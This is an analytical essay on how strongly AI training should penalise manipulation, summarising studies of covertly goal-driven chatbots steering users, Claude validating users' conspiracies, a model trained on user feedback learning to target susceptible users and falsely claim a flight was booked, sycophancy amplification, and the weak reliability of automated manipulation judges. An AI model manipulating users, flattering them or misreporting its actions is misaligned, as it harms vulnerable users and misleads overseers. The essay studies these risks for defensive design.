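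Trials that treat a few hundred people can't rule out rare harms. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a 2026 randomised trial, about 37 per cent of the treatment group and 38 per cent of the control group reported an adverse event, none of them serious by the trial's standard. But if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a treatment group of 322 people would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including such a case.

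Health has something close to an agreed standard of a good outcome. Almost everyone agrees that fewer cases of cervical cancer would be good, though patients disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. The patient usually has the most at stake, with exceptions such as vaccination, which can also protect people the patient might infect.

Medical law has long dealt with advisers who know much more than the people they advise. Under the rules on informed consent, a doctor must explain the significant risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives, and a patient capable of deciding may refuse. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman about a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought that women who heard about this risk would ask for caesareans, which she believed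 were not in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities, and the UK Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have told the woman about the risk.

The obstetrician wrongly blocked a legitimate change by withholding a fact that might have changed her patient's mind. For the same reason, a health penalty should exempt accurate information about risks and alternatives, however much it affects what patients choose.

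Informed consent also requires the adviser to ask first. Hou and colleagues sent parents a letter explaining the study's purpose, risks and benefits, and gave them 14 days to opt out. But the researchers did not communicate directly with the daughters, which they acknowledge may have affected the girls' autonomy. Few people who open a health chatbot at home get a similar explanation or chance to opt out.

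### Argument and deception in politics

Political manipulation can harm people who have never used the system. Suppose that 200,000 of a country's million voters ask an assistant about an election, and it manipulates 5 per cent of them into switching from one candidate to the other. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so 10,000 switches change it by 20,000. If that decides the election, the winner also governs the other 800,000 voters, and nobody can reverse the result until the next election.

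Blocking political influence also has wide effects, because people need to hear arguments to govern themselves. A study of more than 4,200 registered US voters by researchers at WashU and the California Institute of Technology (WashU, 2026) found that AI-written articles warning about false election claims reduced belief in those claims. A penalty on changing political beliefs would discourage an assistant from giving such warnings, but also from spreading the false claims. An assistant that spreads them is a serious danger if AI systems are now more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters, as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports.

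Even a penalty that treats both sides alike can favour one of them. Suppose 600 people in a town oppose a new bypass and 400 support it, and an assistant with good arguments for each side would change the minds of 10 per cent of each group. Sixty people would become supporters and 40 would become opponents, so support would rise from 400 to 420. A penalty that blocked all these changes would keep support at 400. The penalty would protect whichever side was ahead when the designers set the baseline, even though the assistant had manipulated nobody.

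Designers can't resolve this by asking whether the bypass would make the town better off, because that is what the voters disagree about. There is no agreed standard of a good outcome to train the AI towards, and a company that chose its own would be taking sides.

US free-speech law tolerates some false statements to protect open debate. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over an advertisement that supported Martin Luther King and contained several errors, including the number of times police had arrested him. A jury awarded the commissioner $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award and ruled that public officials can win damages for falsehoods about their official conduct only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court reasoned that if critics had to guarantee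 every fact, they would also hold back true statements.

The ruling weighs two errors against each other. A court that wrongly lets a liar off leaves an official's reputation damaged, whereas one that wrongly punishes a critic also discourages other people from speaking. In most civil cases, claimants only have to show that their claim is more likely true than false, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 1 in the threshold rule. The *Sullivan* ruling requires stronger proof, as if silencing an honest critic were the worse error. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the court allowed states to require less of private individuals who sue, partly because they have fewer opportunities to reply in public.

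*Sullivan* limits what governments and courts may do, so a company can still choose a strong penalty for its own system. The case also concerned an advertisement in a national newspaper, which anyone could read and answer. An assistant can tell each voter something different in private, where nobody else can correct it. This is a reason to be stricter about invented facts and hidden tactics than the court was about careless advertising, while still allowing open argument.

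Some political questions have answers that anyone can check. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A strong penalty for giving voters the wrong election date would block almost no legitimate debate, but the same penalty on arguments about tax would block a lot of it.

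### Sellers who profit from influence

In commerce, the company that runs an assistant often earns money by changing what people want. If the penalty misses a manipulation, the buyer loses most and honest competitors lose some sales. If it blocks a legitimate recommendation, the buyer may miss a useful product, but can usually find advice elsewhere. The buyer's own needs and budget also give a fairly clear standard for judging the outcome.

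Buyers can reverse many purchases. EU law, for example, gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases without explaining why. This right doesn't help someone who has gambled away the rent, or a buyer who never realises that the assistant misled her.

US courts tolerate less falsehood in advertising than in politics. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court protected the advertising of drug prices but explained why false advertisements deserve less protection than false political statements. Advertisers can check facts about their own products more easily than reporters can check the news, and the prospect of profit makes them less likely to stop speaking for fear of a penalty. The law already weighs missed falsehoods against blocked speech differently by domain, partly because penalties in commerce are less likely to suppress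 useful speech.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The FTC therefore has to consider what people would lose if it stopped the practice, just as designers of an AI manipulation penalty have to count the legitimate changes it blocks. A separate rule covers deception, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision.

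The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which predates the EU AI Act by almost two decades, focuses more on how a seller influences the decision. It bans misleading practices, and aggressive ones that use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair freedom of choice, when either is likely to lead to a decision the buyer would not otherwise have made. It also lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, or telling a customer that the seller will lose their job unless the customer buys something.

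In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the FTC's unfairness test focuses on outcome harm and the directive on process harm. Designers could borrow from both by giving a short list of tactics a penalty so heavy that it amounts to a ban. For everything else, they could weigh the harm of allowing manipulation against the harm of blocking legitimate change.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared purchases with emotional decisions in a randomised experiment with 233 participants. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations. One group chose products, such as a fitness tracker, while the other chose how to deal with problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and then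 rated them again.

The researchers built three agents from GPT-4o. One was neutral and tried to help the user. They gave the second a hidden goal of steering the user towards one of the harmful options, and gave the third the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

For emotional decisions, 42.3 per cent of choices shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with the second agent, against 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. For purchases, the abstract gives 62.3 against 35.8 per cent, but the results section gives 61.4 against 28.3 per cent. The paper's overall rate for purchases, 49.4 per cent across all three agents, fits the results section better.

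Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation when making financial decisions, but the agent's hidden goal had a similar effect on financial and emotional decisions. Participants made harmful shifts more often in financial decisions even when they talked to the neutral agent. The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts by 29.5 percentage points for emotional decisions and 33.1 for financial ones (26.5 if the abstract is correct), so which domain was affected more depends on which figure is right.

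People noticed manipulation more often when it involved a purchase. Of those who discussed purchases with the third agent, 28.9 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one, compared with 9.7 per cent of those who discussed emotional problems. This somewhat supports a stricter penalty in emotional conversations, where users are less likely to protect themselves.

The experiment can't show how strong either penalty should be, because it measured how often manipulation works, not how much harm it does. Participants spent none of their own money, and the researchers excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, who might have had the most to lose. The agents were also told to manipulate, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant would do it. Google DeepMind's much larger study tested finance, health and public policy separately.

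### When a conversation has no single domain

One of the three products in Sabour and colleagues' experiment was a weight-loss drug, and choosing one could just as easily count as a health decision. Many conversations cross domains like this. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) describes a study in which 12 language models recommended one of four drugs for a patient. They chose a given drug 35.0 per cent of the time without an advertisement for it and 47.6 per cent with one. When models recommended the advertised drug in open answers, they disclosed the advertisement only 29.9 per cent of the time.

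The advertisements did not clearly make models choose worse drugs, so patients may not have been harmed. But sellers had influenced medical answers, usually without disclosure. A system that sorted conversations by topic would classify these conversations as health and apply a penalty that its designers might have chosen without considering sellers.

Designers could apply the strictest penalty of any domain a conversation has touched on, but the strictest penalty would then cover most long conversations. If each message independently has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning health, about 64 per cent of 20-message conversations will mention it. Setting the penalty separately for each attempt at influence would be more precise, since a question about headaches shouldn't affect the penalty on later advice about shoes. However, the system could then learn to present its influence as belonging to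 whichever domain has the lightest penalty, for example by recommending a supplement as a bargain instead of as a treatment.

The system also has to recognise the domain correctly. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million conversations involve a mental health crisis, the rest are about shopping, and a classifier labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. The system will apply the shopping penalty to 1,000 people in crisis. It will also apply the stricter crisis penalty to 49,000 shoppers, who will make up 72 per cent of the people given that penalty. These errors may be hard to reduce in practice, because people in a crisis don't always mention it.

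A filter can take this uncertainty into account without settling on one label. Write $q_d$ for the probability that a conversation belongs to domain $d$, and $p_d$ for the probability that the influence is manipulation if it does. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$\sum_d q_d \, p_d \, C_{\text{miss},d} > \sum_d q_d \, (1-p_d) \, C_{\text{block},d}.$$

Even a small chance that a shopper is in crisis can then justify caution, if manipulating someone in crisis would be bad enough. But designers now also have to say how manipulating a patient compares with manipulating a shopper, which is harder than weighing manipulation against blocked legitimate change within each domain.

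Stakes also vary widely within each domain. Commerce includes buying a sandwich and taking out a mortgage, health includes step counts and suicide, and politics includes parking permits and wars. A single health penalty could be too strong for a walking app and too weak for a chatbot that talks to people with eating disorders.

Defenders of the domain approach can divide each domain further, but they will soon have too little evidence to set each penalty. Suppose designers have 1,000 labelled cases of influence and want a separate penalty for each of four levels of stakes in three domains. They would have an average of about 83 cases for each of the 12 penalties. If 2 per cent of the cases were manipulation, each penalty would have fewer than two cases of manipulation on average, far too few to measure how much manipulation it misses.

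### Vulnerability, reversibility and conflict of interest

Designers could instead base the strength of the penalty on how vulnerable the person is, how easily they could reverse the result and whether anyone profits from influencing them, all of which matter in every domain.

Allowing manipulation and blocking legitimate change both tend to do more harm when the person is vulnerable. A depressed man has more to lose from a manipulative chatbot than most people, but also more to gain from a good one. His condition justifies a heavier penalty on tactics that exploit it, such as telling him that nobody else cares about him, but not on helping him find treatment.

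Identifying vulnerable people can also put them at risk. A system that can tell which users are easily influenced could protect them, but models trained on user feedback have used such information to target them. Predicting who is vulnerable is unreliable too. Sabour and colleagues suggest low self-esteem, unemployment and trust in AI as possible reasons for harmful financial choices, but only self-esteem met the usual standard of statistical significance.

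The EU directive offers a way to avoid profiling individuals. When a seller could foresee that a practice would particularly affect people vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, regulators judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. A company could similarly apply a strict penalty throughout a gambling app or a children's game.

Reversibility mainly affects how much harm a missed manipulation does. A woman who can return a jacket loses little if an assistant manipulated her into buying it, but a patient who stops taking an essential medicine may never recover. Designers can sometimes make mistakes easier to reverse instead of raising the penalty. A shop could accept returns for a year on anything its assistant recommended, which would also reduce what the shop gains from manipulation.

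A conflict of interest affects how likely manipulation is more than how harmful it is. If a company earns a commission on one brand of fitness tracker, its assistant's praise for that brand deserves more suspicion than the same praise from an assistant whose company has no stake in the sale. Designers can learn about many conflicts from the company's contracts before any conversation begins, without guessing the topic or the user's state of mind.

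Sabour and colleagues' experiment is a reason to pay attention to such conflicts, because the agent that had only a hidden goal was about as effective as the one that also had a list of tactics. Penalising known tactics might miss the first agent, whereas removing the hidden goal would deal with both. If the conflict is part of the training objective, as when the system's score includes sales commission, designers should consider removing the commission from the score before adding a penalty to counteract it.

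Some conflicts of interest are less obvious than a sales commission. A free companion app may earn nothing from any particular conversation, but if its owners need people to spend hours on it, they have an interest in keeping a lonely man from calling his friends.

Vulnerability, reversibility and conflicts of interest don't fully replace domains. Someone arguing openly about tax may be neither vulnerable nor the target of a hidden sponsor, and she can change her mind later. A company should still hesitate to decide which of her political opinions are safe to change, because voters don't agree on what counts as a good outcome and changing her opinions affects people outside the conversation. Domains are therefore more useful as a starting point for the penalty, which designers can then adjust for these three features.

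| Domain | Cost of a missed manipulation | Cost of a blocked legitimate change | Direction for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | Mainly harms the patient, sometimes irreversibly; pushes the penalty up | Leaves people without treatment or important facts, especially if they have no other help; pushes it down | Stronger for tactics that exploit illness; weaker for accurate information and requested help |
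| **Politics** | Can affect people who never used the system, at least until the next election; pushes the penalty up | Suppresses debate and may favour one side, with no agreed standard of a good outcome; pushes it down | Weaker for open argument; stronger for hidden tactics and false information about voting |
| **Commerce** | Usually costs the buyer money, which a refund can often restore, but sellers profit from influence; pushes the penalty up overall | Deprives buyers of useful recommendations, though they can often find others; pushes it down slightly | Stronger overall, especially for hidden commissions and purchases that buyers can't reverse |

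## How often AI systems manipulate, and how well it can be detected

Supporters of strong and weak penalties disagree about facts as well as values. Suppose two designers both think that one manipulation is as bad as 100 blocked legitimate changes. The first believes that 2 per cent of influence is manipulative, and the second believes that 0.1 per cent is. The first should then choose the strong penalty from the three invented ones, and the second should choose the weak one.

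When manipulation is rare, nearly everything a penalty acts on is legitimate, so even a low rate of false alarms blocks a lot of legitimate change. With $b$ as the base rate, $B$ as the share of legitimate change that the penalty blocks and $M$ as the share of manipulation that it misses, the number of legitimate changes blocked for each manipulation prevented is

$$\frac{B}{1-M} \times \frac{1-b}{b}.$$

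The first fraction measures how well the penalty separates manipulation from legitimate change, and the second measures how rare manipulation is. The strong penalty blocks 20 per cent of legitimate change and prevents 90 per cent of manipulation. It therefore blocks about 11 legitimate changes for each manipulation it prevents at a base rate of 2 per cent, and 222 at a base rate of 0.1 per cent.

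### The three penalties at a base rate of one in a thousand

The original example had a base rate of 2 per cent. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, an assistant with 100,000 opportunities to influence people would have 100 cases of manipulation and 99,900 of legitimate change. With the same error rates as before, the weak penalty would miss 60 manipulations and block 999 legitimate changes, the medium one would miss 30 and block 4,995, and the strong one would miss 10 and block 19,980.

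Moving from the weak penalty to the medium one now blocks 3,996 more legitimate changes to prevent 30 more manipulations, or about 133 for each manipulation prevented. Moving from medium to strong blocks another 14,985 to prevent another 20, or about 749 for each.

| Stricter option | Cost ratio above which it is better, at a base rate of 2 per cent | Same, at a base rate of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
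| Weak penalty instead of none | 1.2 | 25 |
| Medium penalty instead of weak | 6.5 | 133 |
| Strong penalty instead of medium | 36.8 | 749 |
| Complete ban instead of strong | 392 | 7,992 |

Every boundary is now about 20 times higher. At a cost ratio of 20, the medium penalty was previously the best choice, but having no penalty would now do slightly less harm.

This assumes that the penalties are as accurate as before, which may not be true. The remaining manipulation could be cruder and easier to deter, or it could be the kind that is hardest to detect.

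### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for "situational disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values.

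A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from automated ratings and summaries of groups of conversations.

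Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could give someone false beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude told users they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them and treated technical glitches as proof. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the assistant make moral judgements for them, for instance by repeatedly asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting its answer. Action distortion potential arises when they delegate personal decisions or actions to it, for instance by letting Claude script a whole romantic exchange.

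Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

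The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5 per cent for health and wellness and under 1 per cent for software development. Moderate or severe potential was also more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

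Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Personal topics also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates increased within those topics too. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it could also have happened because different people began leaving ratings or because users became more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

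Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, and this held for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. A company that used ratings to find manipulation would therefore tend to overlook people who still believed what the assistant had told them.

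### Why disempowerment potential is not a rate of manipulation

A conversation can have disempowerment potential because of where it might lead, even if nothing about how the assistant influences the person is manipulative. If a woman asks Claude to write every message in her divorce, she may end up sending words that don't express what she wants, but Claude can do what she asked without bypassing her reasoning. An assistant that invents a fact by mistake can also distort someone's beliefs without manipulating them.

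A person can be manipulated even when their beliefs are accurate and their actions fit their values. For example, if an assistant shames a man into taking up running, which he has always valued, he could still object to how it persuaded him.

Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations where the harm seemed to have happened. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of having taken actions they regretted or that conflicted with their values in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But even a complete count would include harm that didn't come from manipulation.

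The base rate in the penalty calculation is a share of influence episodes, not of conversations. Software development made up about 40 per cent of Claude's conversations, and most requests to fix code give an assistant little opportunity to change what someone wants. Excluding such conversations raises the rate. For example, severe reality distortion cases make up one in 1,300 of all conversations but about one in 97 of those that passed the initial screening. Counting episodes can also lower the rate, because a long conversation about a marriage may contain 50 attempts to influence someone, of which only one is manipulative.

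The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect an AI companion that weakens someone's friendships over several months. It covered only one company's assistant, and the rate could be quite different for a shopping assistant that earns commission.

When the reported rate is this low, small errors in the automated ratings can change it substantially. In a test of 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 matched a human's rating exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to compare conversations about relationships with those about software. But if it wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to 1 per cent of the screened conversations, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, while the reported rate corresponds to only about 1,140 cases. At that error rate, a random sample of 50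 conversations would contain no such mistake about 60 per cent of the time. The model could also miss real cases, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

One in a thousand is a reasonable base rate of manipulation to try in the calculation, but nobody has measured that figure. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, even for Claude.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

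In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to influence people and measured what happened. The study had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, how to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented sleep supplements they preferred. They recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the question and then recorded their view again.

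About a third of the participants learned from static cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them in a particular direction. For one group, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. For the other, they left out that instruction and told Gemini not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

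The researchers checked only the policy conversations for manipulative cues. Gemini used at least one in 30.3 per cent of its responses when they had asked for such cues, and in 8.8 per cent when they had given it only the covert goal.

The results differed much less than the methods did. The table shows how many participants switched sides, among those who initially opposed the view that the cards or Gemini promoted. The percentages come from the paper's participant counts.

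| Domain | Static cards | Gemini with a covert goal only | Gemini told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance** | 35 per cent | 62 per cent | 65 per cent |
| **Public policy** | 31 per cent | 46 per cent | 49 per cent |
| **Health** | 46 per cent | 41 per cent | 55 per cent |

In each domain, the researchers compared how often participants in the two Gemini groups switched sides, strengthened a view they already held, agreed to a further step such as signing a petition, and committed money. They found no significant difference in nine of the 12 comparisons. In the other three, the instruction to use cues made Gemini more effective at strengthening existing views in finance, and at both strengthening views and getting participants to switch sides in health.

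Compared with the cards, Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it also led more people to stake a bonus payment on their chosen investment. Its effects were smallest in health, where, when given only a covert goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. But the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other subjects. The health results therefore don't show that people are naturally resistant to manipulation about their health.

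Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that measured its penalty's error rates only on Americans would have little reason to expect the same rates in India.

No participant talked to a version of Gemini that was simply trying to help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the covert goal from the effect of discussing a question with a capable chatbot. People may have changed their investments because Gemini explained the funds better than six short cards could. In conversations with simulated participants, 1.9 per cent of a helpful version's responses contained a cue, compared with 22.3 per cent for the version with a covert goal. These figures are a rough guide, because simulated conversations produced more than twice as many cues as real ones in both conditions that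 can be compared.

### How well an automated judge recognises manipulative cues

The researchers used another language model to identify the cues. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, this second model was right 94.8 per cent of the time. Its precision (the share of its positive labels that were correct) was 92.8 per cent, and its recall (the share of real cues it found) was 93.8 per cent.

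Precision depends heavily on how common the cues are. Together, the three figures imply that about 39 per cent of the test examples contained the cue, far more than would be expected in ordinary conversations. If instead 100 of 100,000 responses were manipulative, and the judge found 93.8 per cent of them and wrongly labelled 1 per cent of the others, it would catch about 94 manipulative responses and wrongly label 999 legitimate ones. Its precision would fall to less than 9 per cent, although it would be no worse at telling the two apart. If 2 per cent of responses were manipulative, its precision would be about 66 per cent.

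The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a fairly generous assumption, since the test figures imply about 4.6 per cent. The judge's rate on ordinary responses must be lower than 4.6 per cent, because it labelled only 1.9 per cent of the helpful version's simulated responses as manipulative, and some of those labels may have been correct.

Harder examples are a more serious problem. The researchers also tested the judge on responses that an earlier version had labelled as containing a cue, which excluded obviously innocent ones. Compared with two people's labels, its accuracy was 57.3 per cent and its precision 69.9 per cent. If a coach warns a client about heart disease, for example, people can disagree about whether the coach exaggerates the danger, and therefore about whether the warning is a manipulative appeal to fear.

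The human labels were not a reliable standard either. The researchers asked experts to label a few of these harder examples and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the automated judge, slightly better than chance, and -0.046 between the experts and the non-experts, no better than chance.

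A designer who trained a system against this judge would be relying on a detector that works well in obvious cases, but much of the dispute over penalty strength concerns influence that is hard to classify as manipulative or legitimate.

### Penalising cues or changed beliefs

A penalty that cut the rate of manipulative cues from 30.3 to 8.8 per cent of responses would be a success by the usual standards of AI training, but it would do very little to stop a system with a covert goal from changing people's minds. In the policy experiment, 46 per cent of the group with fewer cues switched sides, compared with 49 per cent of the other group.

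Some cues may make a system less persuasive. In the experiment, participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. Still, a penalty that treats every cue equally could remove the less effective tactics and leave the more effective ones.

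For people who care about autonomy, fewer attempts to bypass someone's judgement would still be an improvement. The influence that remained may also have been partly legitimate, since the researchers had told Gemini not to deceive anyone. The covert goal made it suspect, and a judge looking for cues in individual responses wouldn't find that goal.

A penalty on changed beliefs has the opposite weakness. It would apply to the 62 per cent of finance participants who changed sides after talking to Gemini, including anyone who did so because they now understood the risks. It would also apply to many of the people who read only the cards, unless the designers used the cards as the baseline. With that baseline, the health version of Gemini with a covert goal would have incurred no penalty because it changed fewer minds than the cards did, even though it was trying to steer people towards a supplement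 for reasons it hadn't told them.

Designers could require both a manipulative cue and a changed belief before applying the penalty. This would reduce false alarms, but it would miss covert goals pursued through ordinary arguments and guilt trips that don't change beliefs. Whichever signal designers choose, they need to know its error rates on the kind of influence they care about, which they can't infer from the other signal's error rates.

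### How training changes the error rates

Experiments on user feedback provide some evidence for one of the precautionary arguments, that a system trained for reward tends to find whatever manipulation the penalty misses.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs up from simulated users who asked for help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions or political questions. The model had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use by users who wanted approval for it, and to say that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

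In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, by giving them background descriptions which suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately. At that rate, someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

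This experiment shows that harm can concentrate on susceptible users. It doesn't show how often such targeting occurs in practice, because its model and users were much simpler than those of a current commercial assistant. Suppose the 100 manipulations in the example above all fall on 1 per cent of users, who account for 1,000 of the 100,000 influence opportunities. The base rate is then 10 per cent for that group and zero for everyone else. For the susceptible group, the strong penalty becomes the best of the three at a cost ratio of about 6.8. For everyone else, any penalty only blocks legitimate change. Designers who used the average rate of one in a thousand would reject the strong penalty for both groups unless the cost ratio was above 749.

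Williams and colleagues also tried using language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Designers who measure a miss rate before training can therefore underestimate the miss rate for the system they release.

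Later research has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the common method of training a model to score well on a learned reward, which predicts what human raters prefer, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If the reward is $\Delta$ points higher for agreeing with a user's false belief than for correcting it, the standard solution to this training problem gives

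$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_0(\text{agree})}{P_0(\text{correct})} \, e^{\beta \Delta},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that a model chooses only between these two replies and initially agrees 10 per cent of the time. If the reward favours agreement by 1 point, a $\beta$ of 1 raises that to 23 per cent and a $\beta$ of 3 raises it to 69 per cent. The raters' bias is the same in both cases. A penalty of more than 1 point on agreement would reverse the effect, but only if it recognised that the reply was flattery.

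Raters often favour agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, warns that training on such ratings can teach a model to endorse a distressed user's interpretation of events when it should only offer sympathy. It cites OpenAI's decisions to withdraw updates that had made its models too flattering.

But ordinary training doesn't always make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from more replies didn't change the rate of disempowering ones much. Training on this model's scores therefore wouldn't have removed the problem,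 but the scores were better than the users' own thumbs-up ratings would suggest.

Whether harm concentrates on a few people may depend on whether the system can tell different types of user apart. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* notes that when a user's type is hidden, preference learning in theory optimises for an average over all types. A chatbot that couldn't tell who wanted flattery might therefore flatter everybody a little. The rate of manipulation would then be more even across users, and a test on randomly chosen people would be more likely to detect it.

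### What measurements would settle the dispute

Researchers could start by randomly sampling influence episodes from real use, with the users' consent, and asking several people to label each one as manipulation, legitimate change or neither. If one episode in a thousand is manipulation, they would need about 100,000 episodes to find 100 cases. With 100 cases, they could estimate a miss rate of 30 per cent to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the medium penalty from the other two.

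Labelling every episode a detector flags and only a sample of the rest would reduce the work. The sample would still have to be large, because any manipulation the detector misses is among the unflagged episodes. Being 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged episodes involves manipulation would require labelling about 30,000 of them and finding no manipulation.

The judges who label episodes also have to agree with one another, but the raw rate of agreement is almost useless for rare events. If two judges each label 100 of 100,000 episodes as manipulation, with no cases in common, they still agree on 99.8 per cent of episodes. Researchers should therefore report agreement on the cases that at least one judge labelled as manipulation, or a measure that corrects for chance, as Google DeepMind's researchers did.

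Some tests need less judgement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research in which 11 language models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases. If a chatbot tells a husband that he was right about an argument and, given the same facts, tells his wife that she was right, it has falsely reassured at least one of them, and a tester can see this without deciding who was right. Such paired tests detect flattery but would miss a system that pushed both spouses towards the same product.

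To measure both error rates at several penalty strengths, researchers would then have to test systems that differ only in penalty strength, including one trained without a penalty, in the same situations. Some of these situations should be collected after training, because testing only on a fixed set of old tactics would make every penalty look better than it is. The researchers should also report both error rates separately for susceptible users, since an average across all users could hide a penalty's failure in the group in which the manipulation occurs. Neither the study of Claude nor the Gemini experiments involved training a system with a manipulation penalty, so they don't provide either error rate at any penalty strength.

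Better data would still leave some disagreement about definitions. Suppose the judges agree on everything that happened in the transcripts, but those who count only deception and threats as manipulation find it in 0.1 per cent of episodes, while those who also count guilt trips and flattery find it in 2 per cent. With such different base rates, they could choose different penalties even at the same cost ratio. They would have to argue about whether a guilt trip is as bad as a lie, and they could give each its own cost ratio instead of treating them as one category.

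## Which error is easier to notice and undo

Designers who agree on how often a system manipulates people can still disagree about which error they could correct. The precautionary case for a strong penalty assumes that missed manipulation is hidden and lasting, while blocked legitimate change is visible and temporary. On this view, users complain about an overcautious assistant, the company relaxes the penalty, and the help becomes available again. There is now evidence on parts of both assumptions, but it only partly supports them.

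### How long changed beliefs last

The first striking evidence of lasting change came from a study of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to talk them out of the theory, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points on a 100-point scale.

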